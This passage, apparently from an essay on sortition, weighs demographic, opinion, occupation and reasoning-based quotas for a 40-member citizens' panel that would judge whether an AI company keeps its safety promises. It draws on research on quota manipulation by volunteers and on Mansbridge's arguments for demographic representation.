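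In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether demographic quotas could have produced the same balance without asking people about climate. They drew simulated panels of 40 from 1,151 people who had answered a UK survey, then calculated what share of a panel's seats would have to go to different people for its levels of concern about climate to match those of all 1,151.

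| How they drew the panel | Average error | Seats out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 9.4% | 3.8 |
| With quotas on seven demographic traits | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| With quotas on the same traits and party | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| With quotas on the same traits, party and climate concern | 3.5% | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did no better than chance, and adding party barely helped, even though party and climate concern were moderately related. The same would probably happen with opinions about AI, since demographic traits explain so little of the variance in them. But the test was slightly unfair to demographic quotas, because the researchers wanted panels to match the survey sample they drew from, so there was no skew for the quotas to correct. If young people had been missing from a real pool of volunteers and had held different views, an age quota would have helped more.

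People can share an opinion for different reasons, so concern about AI is still not a way of thinking. Landemore describes gender and ethnicity as possible causes of cognitive diversity, and differences of opinion as symptoms of it. A quota based on demographics or opinions is therefore a proxy for cognitive diversity. An opinion quota at least prevents a panel from starting out in agreement, so the panel will probably include someone who questions what the others take for granted.

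### Gaming the quotas

Quotas give volunteers a reason to lie about which category they belong to. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 40 seats, so the average volunteer has a 4 percent chance of being chosen. If the organisers reserve two seats for a category with two volunteers, both are certain to get in. A third person who falsely claims to belong to the category has a 67 percent chance.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) cites a proof that, under two selection algorithms designed to be fair, lying can raise a volunteer's chance of being chosen by almost 100 percentage points. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain that one of these algorithms, Leximin, raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest. They designed another algorithm that keeps everyone's chance closer to the average. But in four of the nine real datasets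 they studied, the quotas were so tight that at least one volunteer was certain to be chosen under any algorithm.

Organisers have told Baharav and Flanigan that some volunteers lie about themselves. They usually claim to belong to a more marginalised group, especially when the claim is hard to check, and they mostly act alone. More of them might coordinate if a panel's verdict could cost an AI company a lot of money. Opinions are the easiest to fake, because nobody can prove that a volunteer who claims to trust OpenAI doesn't. Occupations are easier to check, since organisers can ask for a payslip or a professional licence.

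### Measuring how people reason

If neither demographics nor opinions are a good guide to how people think, organisers could try to measure it directly. There are at least three ways to do so.

To map cause and effect, each person lists the things that determine whether an AI company keeps a safety promise and draws arrows between them. One person might draw an arrow from competition to rushed testing, and another from the threat of fines to careful testing. Researchers then compare the arrows. If two people draw six arrows each and three are the same, their maps share three of nine different arrows, an overlap of a third. The fishery models by Aminpour and colleagues combined people's beliefs in a similar way.

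These maps show a person's predictive model fairly directly, but they depend on how researchers collect them. People who choose from a fixed list of causes can't add one that the researchers missed. If people use their own words instead, someone has to decide whether "greed" and "pressure from investors" mean the same thing. People may also draw a map that they don't use when they make real judgments.

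In a think-aloud protocol, people say what they are thinking as they read, for example, a company's explanation of why it broke a promise. Researchers note whether each person checks the company's record, asks who paid for the tests or reacts to the tone. This can reveal heuristics that a map leaves out. But people can't report a judgment they make without noticing, and having to talk may change how they think. Fluent speakers may also appear to use more heuristics than quiet ones. Language models could do much of the sorting cheaply, but a person would still have to decide which differences count.

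To measure the **correlation of errors**, researchers ask people many questions with known answers and check whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three volunteers estimate how many weeks each of four companies took to publish a safety report. The table shows how many weeks off each estimate was, with a plus sign for estimates that were too high.

| | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Company 4 |
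| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dina | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Eli | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 |
| Farah | −1 | +2 | −2 | +1 |

Dina, Eli and Farah are equally accurate alone, each with an average squared error of 2.5. Dina's errors correlate with Eli's at 0.8, so averaging their estimates reduces the squared error only to 2.25. Her errors are uncorrelated with Farah's, so averaging her estimates with Farah's reduces it to 1.25. Farah would therefore be a better addition than Eli to a panel that already includes Dina.

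This measure is the closest to what makes an averaged estimate more accurate, but it requires many questions. With 25, the margin of error for a correlation near zero is about ±0.4, and with 100 it is still about ±0.2. The measure also doesn't distinguish an original thinker from someone who guesses at random, since neither makes the same mistakes as Dina. And people whose errors differ on publication dates may make the same error about catastrophes.

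Real differences in thinking seem to affect the correlation between people's errors much less than Landemore claims. In a passage that Kelly quotes, she says that cognitive diversity ensures that people's votes are negatively correlated, so that where one person is wrong another is likely to be right. But even the errors of intuitive and analytical judges in Keck and Tang's football experiment were positively correlated.

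### Four ways to fill 40 seats

Suppose a government wants a panel of 40 to judge whether an AI company will keep its promise to delay any model that fails a safety test.

| Rule | What organisers measure | What it adds | How people could game it | Cost in legitimacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain lottery among volunteers | Nothing | A sample of the volunteers' variety, including kinds nobody thought to list | Lying gains nothing, but campaigners can urge invited supporters to accept | Every volunteer has the same chance, but the panel may look nothing like the public |
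| Lottery with demographic quotas | Traits such as gender, age, ethnicity and education | A panel that resembles the public on those traits, but little extra variety in thinking | Claim a scarce identity that is hard to check | Volunteers have unequal chances, though many assemblies already work this way |
| Lottery with quotas on attitudes or occupation | Trust in AI companies, or work experience | A range of starting opinions, or knowledge that bears on the question | Fake an opinion; a job is harder to fake | People will dispute which opinions and jobs deserve seats |
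| Direct selection on reasoning | Maps, spoken reasoning or past errors | The kind of difference the theorems need, if the test works | Learn to give unusual answers; organisers can also pick a test that suits them | High, because outsiders can't easily see why anyone got a seat |

The plain lottery can produce a lopsided panel, even though it looks fair. Even if equal numbers of men and women volunteer, one gender will get 14 seats or fewer about 8 percent of the time. If 4 percent of the volunteers belong to a minority, there is a 20 percent chance that none of them gets a seat.

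Occupation quotas are more useful for judging AI risk than for most questions. Suppose that 2 percent of adults have worked as auditors or safety inspectors, and so have seen how companies behave when somebody checks on them. A lottery for a 40-seat panel would have a 45 percent chance of including none of them, whereas a quota could guarantee four. The organisers could fill the other 36 seats by lot, in case a useful idea comes from somebody they would not have thought to invite.

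Setting quotas for trust in AI companies is awkward because that trust is closely related to what the panel has to judge. About six in ten US adults lack confidence in AI companies, so a proportional panel of 40 would start with 24 people who doubt them. The company could complain that the panel had made up its mind before hearing any evidence. But a panel chosen without the quota will also start with some mix of opinions, which nobody will know.

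Even if nobody cheats, directly selecting the 40 people whose maps differ most will favour people with strange maps, whether or not those maps are any good. Hong and Page's original measure of diversity had a similar flaw, because it rewarded differences that didn't help the group. Until somebody shows that a measure predicts better judgments, it seems wiser to use it to study panels chosen in other ways. Researchers could, for example, check whether the maps of panels with demographic quotas overlap less than those of panels without them.

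The public might not object in principle to choosing panel members by how they think. Kalayci and colleagues asked people in the UK which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. Shared politics or, for a climate assembly, shared concern about climate mattered more than any demographic trait. One respondent wrote that "how and why they think and decide is relevant". Demographics still mattered, especially to young people. For a general-purpose assembly, people aged 16 to 29 were about 21 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate from another age group than one from their own.

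### Mansbridge's case for demographic representation

Some reasons for demographic quotas also don't depend on people thinking differently. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) answers the title's question with "a contingent yes" for elected legislatures. She thinks representatives who share a disadvantaged group's experiences are worth having in some circumstances, including when groups mistrust each other or when interests aren't yet clearly defined.

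Mistrust gets in the way of communication. In 1970 Birch Bayh was arguably the US senator most sympathetic to the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed women equal rights under the Constitution. He suggested a clearer wording, but the amendment's supporters distrusted him and rejected it. A young man on his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical". Mansbridge believes that a powerful woman senator might have persuaded them, and that the amendment would then very probably have passed. We can't check that, but the explanation requires only that the supporters were more willing to listen to a woman, not that women reason differently from men.

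Unformed interests are those that people haven't yet worked out and parties haven't taken positions on. In 1993 the Senate was about to renew a patent on a design that featured the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, noticed, objected, and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes. No voter could have asked her about it beforehand, because nobody knew it would come up. Mansbridge's *Contingent Yes Revisited* gives the Black Maternal Health Caucus in Congress as a more recent example. Many questions about AI are also at this stage, such as what a company owes people whose work it used to train a model.

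This second argument comes close to step 2, since Moseley-Braun noticed something her colleagues had missed. But she mainly drew attention to an interest they were neglecting, which makes a decision fairer whether or not it makes a forecast more accurate. Mansbridge gives two further reasons, both unrelated to the quality of discussion. Seeing members of a group in power counters the idea that the group is unfit to rule, and it can strengthen the group's attachment to a political system that once excluded them.

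The argument about mistrust is probably stronger for race than for gender. Mansbridge cites a study by Claudine Gay in which Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if the representative was Black. When Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study with women, she found no such effect. Members of an AI panel have no constituents, so they would benefit less from this kind of contact, but they might still need frank testimony. Someone who thinks a hiring algorithm rejected them because of their race may say more to a panel that isn't entirely white.

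A group may need more than one seat, even though one person is in theory enough to bring its perspective into a discussion. Mansbridge says people from disadvantaged groups may not voice an unpopular view unless others like them are present, and one member can't convey the disagreements within a group. The organisers of France's climate convention recruited two people in deep poverty among its 150 members. Lever calls this "sheer tokenism" unless the organisers also tried to make sure that the two could explain what climate policy might mean for them.

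Mansbridge thinks the greatest drawback of choosing people by demographic group is that it encourages the belief that all women, or all Black people, share some essential nature. She would limit this harm by giving the historical reason for each group's seats, such as past laws that kept its members from voting, and by ending the arrangement once such barriers are gone. Organisers who tell a panel that its women are there to provide "the female perspective" on AI would reinforce that belief.
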